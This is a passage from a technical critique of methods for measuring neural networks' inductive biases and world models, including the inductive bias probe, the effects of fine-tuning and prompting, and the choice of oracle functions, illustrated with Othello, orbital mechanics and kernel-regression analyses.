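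Variance matters for the language models. For the smallest one, the average log-likelihood on smooth functions under the squared exponential kernel with length scale 8 was −6,390, which corresponds to a typical miss of more than 100 standard deviations. At that distance, a wider distribution can give the answer a higher likelihood even if its mean is further away.

However, it cannot be the whole explanation for the Gaussian processes. A process that predicts its mean has ŷ = μ under its own kernel, so the second term of the log-likelihood is zero, and widening the distribution would only make the first term worse. The processes that made the predictions probably differed from those that scored them in another way. One candidate is the assumed output variance, since the scoring processes used a variance of 1 and the functions came from kernels with a variance of 0.001.

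The correction added the same variance τ² to every distribution, replacing v with v + τ². Akata and colleagues estimated τ² from the errors under all the kernels together. In an invented example, a prediction lies 0.3 from the mean of a smooth kernel, whose variance is 0.01, and 0.5 from the mean of a rough kernel, whose variance is 0.25.

| Kernel | Distance from mean | Log-likelihood, τ² = 0 | Log-likelihood, τ² = 0.08 |
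|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 0.3 | −3.12 | −0.21 |
| Rough | 0.5 | −0.73 | −0.74 |

The correction changes the winner from the rough kernel to the smooth one, whose mean is closer to the model's answers. When τ² is large compared with v, the winner is essentially the kernel whose mean predictions are closest to those answers, which is the right criterion for a learner that reports means.

After the correction, the kernels that best matched the answers of the base models (those without further training) appeared smoother than before, though this depended partly on the functions in the prompt. Within the squared exponential family, the answers were still more likely under short length scales, which Akata and colleagues take as evidence of a bias toward less predictable functions. These results leave the direction of the bias for functions of one variable unsettled, although the paper's abstract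 reports only the bias toward rougher kernels.

For functions of three or four variables, the uncorrected analysis favoured the squared exponential, and Akata and colleagues infer that the models are biased toward smoother functions in higher dimensions. The results are weak evidence for this. A kernel that learned nothing from the examples would assign every output a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Over the 19,200 predictions, its total log-likelihood would be about −17,600 if the answers were close to zero. With four variables, the smallest model's totals were −16,900 under Matérn ½ and −14,400 under the squared exponential. The examples were too far apart to constrain the predictions much, and when answers lie close to the mean, a narrower distribution gives them a higher likelihood.

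The researchers also trained models on smooth functions to see whether the bias would shift. After 2,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning, the smallest model's average on smooth functions under the squared exponential kernel with length scale 8 rose from −6,390 to −3,830. Reinforcement learning that rewarded small errors raised it to −3,990. On jagged functions, supervised fine-tuning lowered the average from −5,030 to −5,980, while reinforcement learning raised it to −3,780. But on smooth functions, both methods also raised the likelihood under every shorter length scale. More accurate answers would have this effect even if the model's bias had not changed. Akata and colleagues suggest the same explanation for similar results with Llama-3.1-8B.

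A different experiment would avoid having to treat answers as draws. Keep the inputs in the prompt fixed, give their labels independent random values with variance 1, and repeat the prompt many times. If the model behaves like kernel regression, the covariance between its prediction at x and the label yᵢ is the i-th entry of

k(x, X)(K + λI)⁻¹

which is the weight that the prediction places on that example. Under strong regularisation this is k(x, xᵢ)/λ, the kernel applied once instead of twice, so a preference of 4 to 1 would appear as 4 to 1. Weak regularisation would still flatten it. The method does not work with one random label per state, because examples in the same state then always have identical labels and there is no way to separate their weights.

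## When agreement is evidence of bias: the assumptions and the objections to them

Kernel regression shows that correlations between predictions depend on the labels and the training as well as on the learner's bias, and in neural networks training noise can weaken them further. A table of matching predictions therefore doesn't establish by itself what a network is biased toward. The inference that Vafa and colleagues draw from such a table needs four premises:

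1. The small datasets leave the predictions for the held-out inputs open.
2. Adaptation reveals a bias that the pretrained model already had, and does not create it.
3. Agreement picks out the postulated state and not some other one.
4. The functions that the oracle may use are the right standard.

If all four assumptions hold, a network has a bias toward the postulated state if and only if its predictions agree in the same way as the oracle's.

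### 1. The datasets leave the held-out inputs open

If the labels already determine the output for a held-out input, agreement on that input shows only that the learner has fitted its data. With too few labels, agreement may instead come from a default answer.

Vafa and colleagues varied the number of labelled Othello examples in each dataset. The table gives the pretrained transformer's scores. The last two columns, calculated from the scores, show how often two predictions match.

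| Examples | R-IB | D-IB | Same board: match | Different boards: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.862 | 0.363 | 93% | 82% |
| 50 | 0.721 | 0.610 | 86% | 70% |
| 100 | 0.703 | 0.624 | 85% | 69% |
| 500 | 0.578 | 0.853 | 79% | 57% |

With ten examples, the transformer seems to give the same board consistent predictions but hardly distinguishes one board from another. With 500, it distinguishes boards fairly well but often gives the same board different predictions. The pretrained weights are the same in every row, so a score depends on the dataset size as well as the model.

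Default answers can explain much of the change in D-IB. If a learner follows the board but answers 0 for any unlabelled board, its D-IB for two boards that each account for 1% of the inputs is 1 − 0.98ⁿ with n examples. This is 0.18 with ten examples, 0.87 with 100 and almost 1 with 500, although the learner's rule never changes.

Default answers also inflate R-IB when labels are scarce. With ten examples, the transformer's predictions match in 93% of fits when the boards are identical, but they also match in 82% when the boards differ, so most of the agreement on identical boards is not evidence of a bias toward the board. With 500 examples, the transformer makes different predictions for the same board in about a fifth of fits. This is better evidence that the bias is weak, because by then the predictions depend on the labels.

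The sum R-IB + D-IB, which is 1 when agreement does not depend on the board and 2 for a perfect learner, removes some of this effect. But the sums for the five pretrained networks also change with the number of examples:

| R-IB + D-IB | 10 examples | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 1.20 | 1.40 | 1.43 | 1.41 |
| LSTM | 1.12 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.32 |
| Transformer | 1.23 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.43 |
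| Mamba | 1.28 | 1.43 | 1.41 | 1.52 |
| Mamba-2 | 1.30 | 1.39 | 1.35 | 1.53 |

The RNN has the highest sum with 100 examples but the second lowest, after the LSTM, with 500. The ranking of the architectures therefore depends on the number of examples.

The cause of the rise at 500 labels is uncertain. With more labels, a learner has more information about which inputs belong together, but a learner that merely copies from similar examples also has closer ones to copy. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned for 100 steps at every size. If each step used the same number of examples, the networks with 500 labels processed each label a fifth as often as those with 100.

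In a second set of runs, they kept the number of examples at 100 and varied the number of fine-tuning steps:

| Network | R-IB: 10 steps | 50 steps | 500 steps | D-IB: 10 steps | 50 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.759 | 0.670 | 0.550 | 0.631 | 0.756 | 0.868 |
| LSTM | 0.805 | 0.576 | 0.553 | 0.510 | 0.605 | 0.615 |
| Transformer | 0.775 | 0.712 | 0.714 | 0.585 | 0.619 | 0.629 |
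| Mamba | 0.775 | 0.698 | 0.683 | 0.730 | 0.707 | 0.710 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.766 | 0.653 | 0.673 | 0.663 | 0.693 | 0.692 |

Most of the change happens in the first 50 steps. Between 50 and 500 steps, only the RNN's scores change much, and the other four networks' scores each change by at most 0.023. Training length therefore matters less than dataset size, as long as the network has trained enough to respond to its labels.

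A defender of the probe can accept all this. Fewer functions fit the data as labels accumulate, so the score need not be the same at every dataset size. But then a statement such as "the transformer has a weak bias toward the board" must include the dataset size, and a comparison between networks should hold at several sizes.

An experimenter can test whether the datasets leave the outputs on held-out inputs undetermined by fitting two simple learners with known rules. For the walker on a line, one learner could predict from the position and the other from the last move. If the two rarely disagree on the held-out inputs, neither the datasets nor the network's agreement can distinguish these two biases.

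### 2. Adaptation reveals the bias and does not create it

Fine-tuning changes the network that the researcher wants to measure. Internò and colleagues compare this to the observer effect in physics, where measuring something disturbs it. They argue that fine-tuning can give a network new knowledge and destroy knowledge it already had.

Their alternative keeps the network frozen. They record its internal activations h and fit a single linear formula, Wh + b, that has to predict a physical quantity at every time step. They then test the formula on simulations with conditions outside the training range. To justify the method, they derive a bound on the formula's expected squared error:

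error ≤ C₁ε + C₂K²Var(x) + (a small term for the length of the time step)

Here ε is the network's error in predicting the next state, K measures how strongly the physical quantity curves as the state changes, Var(x) is the variance of the states, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. If the network predicts well and the quantity is not too curved, the linear formula should work. The derivation assumes that the network predicts by adding a change to the current state, and that the step from the activations to that change is nearly linear. The bound therefore gives a reason to try the method but does not guarantee that it works for every network.

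Internò and colleagues compared frozen and fine-tuned networks on the total internal energy of a simulated supernova and the force in planetary orbits. The errors are average percentages of the true value.

| Method | Supernova: error | Orbits: error | Orbits: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear formula on the raw inputs | 142.1% | 65.2% | 0.45 |
| Linear formula on the frozen network | 140.4% | 24.5% | 0.91 |
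| Small neural network on the frozen network | 125.5% | 22.5% | 0.88 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 65.0% | 45.3% | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning all layers | 18.3% | 81.5% | 0.05 |

The networks in the supernova experiment predicted the explosion poorly, and the linear formula on frozen activations had an error above 100%, worse than always predicting zero. Full fine-tuning reduced the error to 18.3%. Internò and colleagues call this deceptively low because, in their view, the network learned to compute the energy during fine-tuning. This is plausible, since a network could learn the energy directly from the inputs, which include density, pressure and temperature. However, the 18.3% is uncertain, with a reported margin of 18.5 percentage points.

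The methods gave similar results in two other fluid simulations, where the networks predicted better. On a turbulent layer of gas, the error was 36.9% for the frozen network and 41.2% after full fine-tuning. On the outer layers of a red supergiant star, the errors were 18.2% and 21.1%, respectively.

For the orbits, fine-tuning made the result much worse. In a test on the solar system's planets, the fine-tuned network's force predictions for Jupiter had a correlation of about −0.9 with the true forces, so they tended to point the wrong way. Internò and colleagues traced the damage to the deeper layers, where the weights changed by about 10% and the activations no longer resembled the originals. In the neurons that changed most, the highest correlation with the planet's speed or distance fell by about 0.15, while the highest correlation with its mass stayed the same. The researchers conclude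 that fine-tuning erased the information about motion.

"Erased" is too strong for a drop of 0.15, and other neurons may have taken over some of the information. The comparison may also have been uneven, because the fine-tuning data contained only one star mass, while the linear formula was trained, according to the listed settings, on 10,000 examples from the pretraining distribution. The formula was also only partly successful. The best short equation the researchers found to match its predictions combined an inverse-square term with a sine term that they attribute to noise, and two simpler candidates had no inverse-square term.

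More importantly, neither experiment measured agreement. Internò and colleagues call full fine-tuning the inductive bias probe, but they fine-tuned for one physical quantity and scored the predictions for accuracy. The supernova result shows that accuracy after fine-tuning can be a poor guide to what a network learned in pretraining, but it does not show that the probe would have found a bias toward the star's physical state. The orbit result is a more direct challenge, because Vafa and colleagues used the same kind of force test as supporting evidence.

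The probe's defenders can also reply that bias is a property of the learning algorithm, which Vafa and colleagues take to be the model together with its adaptation, rather than the frozen weights alone. A network's activations may contain information about force that the network does not use when it adapts.

This reply works, but it means that a poor result shows only that this model, fine-tuned in this way, does not extrapolate from the postulated state. The title *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* suggests a broader claim, that pretraining failed to find the state. To support that claim, the result would have to hold for several methods of adaptation.

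#### Prompting and fine-tuning on the same examples

How a model is adapted can change how it extrapolates, even when its accuracy stays the same. In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) taught the language model Llama3-8B to sort pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99 into two classes with the meaningless names "Baz" and "Rud". A straight line through the square of possible pairs separated the classes. The researchers gave the model the same examples in the same order, either in a prompt or as fine-tuning data, then recorded its answer for all 10,000 pairs.

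Both methods reached similar accuracy at similar speed, but the maps of their answers differed. With few examples, the prompted model tended to extend an example's label to other pairs in the same row or column, which shared one of its numbers. It also tended toward a boundary near the diagonal, as if the task were to say which number is larger. Its boundary was too steep when the true one was at 30 degrees and too shallow when the true one was at 60 degrees. The fine-tuned model also did better on horizontal, vertical and diagonal boundaries, but its bias toward the diagonal was weaker.

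When the two classes strictly alternated in the prompt, the model continued the pattern and put every new pair in the first class, whatever its numbers, even if the prompt had labelled that pair as the second class. In an agreement experiment with such prompts, all predictions would match, giving an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0 because of the order of the examples rather than the inputs. Experimenters who run the probe by prompting should therefore shuffle the examples, though longer repeating patterns had little or no effect on accuracy.

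The internal activations differed too. After fine-tuning, they formed two clusters that pointed in opposite directions, one for each class, whereas with prompting they still distinguished individual inputs. LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, reduced the clustering but did not make the activations resemble those from prompting. Confavreux and colleagues found the same preferences for rows, columns and the diagonal in models from two other families. They caution that all their tasks were sorting problems with two inputs, that they did not try every fine-tuning setting, and that the link between activations and bias is only a correlation.

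They did not calculate pairwise agreement, but could do so with a small change to their design. For each angle of the boundary, they trained on 20 different sets of examples and recorded predictions on the same grid. Drawing a new random angle for each set would avoid the problem of all the sets sharing one task. The prediction tables for prompting and fine-tuning would then show which pairs of inputs each method treats alike.

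#### How fine-tuning can hide what pretraining did

Good predictions in pretraining do not determine a network's bias, because two pretrained networks can make identical predictions before fine-tuning and have different biases afterwards. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, point out that different weights can compute the same function but respond differently to further training. Suppose a very small network predicts vwx, where x is the input and v and w are weights. It predicts x both when v = w = 1 and when v = 0.1 and w = 10. But a small training step changes the prediction in proportion to v² + w², which is 2 in the first case and 100.01 in the second. If a network has several such features, those with larger v² + w² change first, so fine-tuning favours functions that use them.

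Anguita and colleagues show that the bias after fine-tuning may not depend on pretraining at all. In their simple linear networks, suppose that the weights start very small before pretraining and that the two layers start at equal scale. Fine-tuning then begins with a weight in the kernel for each feature that is proportional to

2|β| + γ²

where β is the feature's coefficient after pretraining and γ is the size of the new output weights for fine-tuning. With γ = 1, a feature with β = 1 has three times the weight of an unused feature. With γ = 10, the ratio is 102 to 100, and the network treats the two almost equally. Pretraining also drops out under other settings, for example when the first layer starts much smaller than the second and the new output weights are close to zero. The network then prefers functions with few features, but it doesn't matter whether pretraining used those features.

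Resetting the output layer to large weights could therefore make a well-pretrained network look as though it had learned nothing useful. Anguita and colleagues tested image networks by pretraining them on 98 classes and fine-tuning them on two others. Smaller output weights improved generalisation at intermediate dataset sizes, so the size of these weights matters beyond the simple model. However, the image networks don't satisfy the theory's assumptions.

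The first control is an untrained network with the same architecture and fine-tuning recipe. Vafa and colleagues reported this control for the lattice and Othello but not for the orbits, and Internò and colleagues reported none for the supernova.

A second check is to repeat the probe with several kinds of adaptation: a linear formula on frozen activations, fine-tuning of the last layer, full fine-tuning with different output weights, and, where possible, prompting. Fitting a linear formula is also a learning algorithm, so researchers can run it on all 100 datasets and compute agreement in the usual way. If every method gives roughly the same pattern and the untrained network does not, the pattern very likely comes from pretraining. If only the linear formula on frozen activations follows the postulated state, the network had the state in an accessible form but fine-tuning did not use it.

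The runs with different numbers of fine-tuning steps provide a little evidence that longer fine-tuning does not keep destroying a bias toward the Othello board. If it did, the scores should have continued to fall, but for most networks they barely changed after 50 steps. The sum R-IB + D-IB did fall between 10 and 50 steps for four of the five networks, most of all for the LSTM, from 1.32 to 1.18. Fine-tuning could have damaged the bias early, but kernel regression also exaggerates a learner's preferences when training stops early, so the sum after ten steps may have been inflated.

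### 3. Agreement picks out the postulated state

Even if a network gets perfect scores at a reasonable dataset size and under every kind of adaptation, it may not follow the postulated state, because another state may produce the same agreement among its predictions.

One possibility is a coarser state, which merges some of the postulated ones. A learner that follows it gives inputs in the same postulated state the same prediction, so its R-IB is 1. Let s be the share of different-state pairs that the coarser state merges. These pairs always match. If every merged group has its own random label, the remaining pairs match half the time, so

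A_diff = s + (1 − s)/2

D-IB = 2(1 − A_diff) = 1 − s

The test can therefore detect a coarser state only if the held-out inputs include enough pairs that the coarser state merges. On the five-position line, a learner that groups positions by their legal moves merges about 40% of the pairs, so its D-IB is about 0.60, low enough to notice. In the Othello test, fewer than 1% of the pairs of different boards have the same legal moves. If every group of boards with the same legal moves had a labelled example, a learner that tracked only the legal moves would have a D-IB above 0.99, and the test could not distinguish it from one that tracked the whole board.

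The probe can fail to detect that a learner uses a finer state than the one being tested. For example, a learner might distinguish walks by their final position and by whether they have an even or odd number of moves, which gives it ten states instead of five. The probe assigns labels by position, so even and odd walks that end at position 2 always have the same label in a dataset. With 100 examples, the dataset almost certainly contains both kinds of walk for every position. The learner therefore gives both kinds the same prediction in every fit, and its R-IB and D-IB are both perfect.

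The experimenter has to give even and odd walks separate random labels to expose the finer state. A learner with ten states can then extrapolate different labels to the two kinds of walk, while a learner with five predicts the same label for both. More generally, the experimenter can test for each rival to the postulated state by generating labels from that rival and checking whether the network extrapolates them.

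A different state can also be correlated with the postulated one, as the set of squares played is correlated with the board in Othello. We can distinguish the two hypotheses by choosing held-out inputs on which they differ. For a walker, some pairs of inputs should share their position but not their last move, and others should share their last move but not their position. Comparing agreement between these two groups is more informative than comparing all same-position pairs with all other pairs.

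Reizinger and colleagues give a clear example of why ordinary test data may not contain such inputs. They trained transformers on strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as "aaabbb". These strings obey two rules. They have as many a's as b's, and an a never follows a b. Because all the test strings obey both rules, a network could learn both or only one and have the same test loss. The researchers then gave the transformers beginnings that broke the second rule, such as "abaa", and checked whether the completed strings still had equal numbers of a's and b's.

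The model followed the rule in 43.7% of cases, averaged over 20 seeds, compared with none before training. Two other versions had extra training that encouraged or discouraged equal numbers on such beginnings. All three reached the same minimal test loss but followed the rule at very different rates.

A bad score leaves even more possibilities open, and Vafa and colleagues call for methods that would construct the network's implicit world model automatically. Their own alternative, grouping boards by legal moves, was another hypothesis they had to propose before testing it.

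Grouping columns of the prediction table that usually match may suggest hypotheses about the state, but it provides only a list of inputs, not a rule for sorting new ones. The researcher has to propose a rule that explains the groups, then test it on new inputs and datasets, because a rule chosen to fit one table will overfit it.

The inputs may also not fall into distinct groups. If the predictions for a and b match in 90% of fits, and those for b and c match in 90%, then those for a and c can match in as few as 80%. A long enough chain of such pairs can connect two inputs whose predictions match no more often than chance. A network that gives similar boards similar predictions could produce such chains, and any division into states would then separate some inputs that it treats almost alike. Its bias would be easier to describe with a kernel than with a list of states.

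The method therefore tests hypotheses about the state rather than discovering it. It is most informative when several specific hypotheses predict different levels of agreement, as Newtonian and Keplerian states do for some pairs of orbits.

### 4. The oracle's admissible functions are the right standard

A world model limits which inputs can receive different outputs, but it does not determine which functions of the state a good learner should prefer. Vafa and colleagues choose these functions through the oracle's set G. For the lattice and Othello, G contains every assignment of 0 or 1 to the states; for the orbits, it contains linear functions of the state.

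When G contains every assignment, a learner needs to treat neighbouring states as unrelated to get a perfect D-IB, and a sensible learner may not do that. Suppose a dataset labels only positions 1, 3 and 5 on the line, and a learner gives positions 2 and 4 the label of position 3. It fits all its data and uses only the walker's position. But its predictions for positions 2, 3 and 4 always match, so three of the ten pairs of positions always agree. The other seven pairs match half the time, so A_diff is 0.65 and D-IB is 0.70. An oracle that tosses a coin for positions 2 and 4 has a D-IB of 1.

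This hardly matters in the lattice experiment, where every position almost always has a label. But in Othello, a network that infers missing labels from similar boards gets a lower score. That penalty is appropriate if the network is meant to learn arbitrary facts about individual boards, since treating boards as unrelated helps there, but not if it is meant for tasks such as Majority Tiles.

Another problem is that the functions used for the orbits are linear, while few of the quantities that matter in Newtonian mechanics are linear in position, velocity and mass. Force depends on the product of the masses and the inverse square of the distance, kinetic energy on the mass and the square of the speed, and angular momentum on a product of mass, position and velocity. A random linear function adds a multiple of a mass to a multiple of a velocity, which has no physical meaning. A network biased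 toward the quantities physicists use might extrapolate such labels badly, while one that merely stored the six components of the state in an accessible form might do well.

Vafa and colleagues can answer that the probe is meant to test for the state, not for a particular law. A learner with access to the state should be able to learn simple functions of it, and linear ones are about the simplest. They got similar results with a small neural network as the oracle, but the labels were still linear, so a good neural network would have learned nearly the same functions. Testing the choice of linear functions properly requires changing the labels along with the oracle. Their force experiments do use a physical quantity, but they measure accuracy, not agreement.

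The choice of function can reverse the conclusion. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, pretrained a transformer on seven geometric tasks about 5,075 real cities, such as calculating the distance between two cities or deciding whether two line segments cross. The network received code numbers for the cities but never their coordinates, yet a map of the world was visible in its activations after training. Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic Ocean and fine-tuned the network on one task at a time with examples that included them. The fine-tuning data also contained some of the original training data and a small set of examples covering several tasks.

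Fine-tuning on angles let the network use the new cities in all the other tasks, but fine-tuning on distances helped only with distances. Both tasks are functions of the same coordinates, so the postulated state is the same. A researcher who tried only angles would conclude that the network adapts through a shared map, while one who tried only distances would conclude that it doesn't. Park measured accuracy on the new cities rather than pairwise agreement, but the conclusion could reverse in the same way for a probe whose datasets all come from one kind of function.

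To check the standard, an experimenter can choose several sets of functions in advance and run the whole probe with each, changing the labels and the oracle together. For the orbits, one set could contain linear functions, another smooth random functions of the state, and a third physical quantities such as force and energy with random coefficients. If the network matches the oracle for smooth functions but not for arbitrary ones, it has a bias toward a narrower class of functions of the right state. If it fails to match the oracle for every set, and an untrained network does no worse, the case against a bias toward that state is much stronger.

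A more realistic benchmark than the oracle would help with each set, because the network has to find its function by fine-tuning and the oracle does not. A researcher could train a second network of the same kind on the true states, then fine-tune it with the same recipe and datasets. Its score would show how close a network that has the state can come to the oracle. If the original network scored lower, the fine-tuning or the chosen functions would be less likely to explain the difference.
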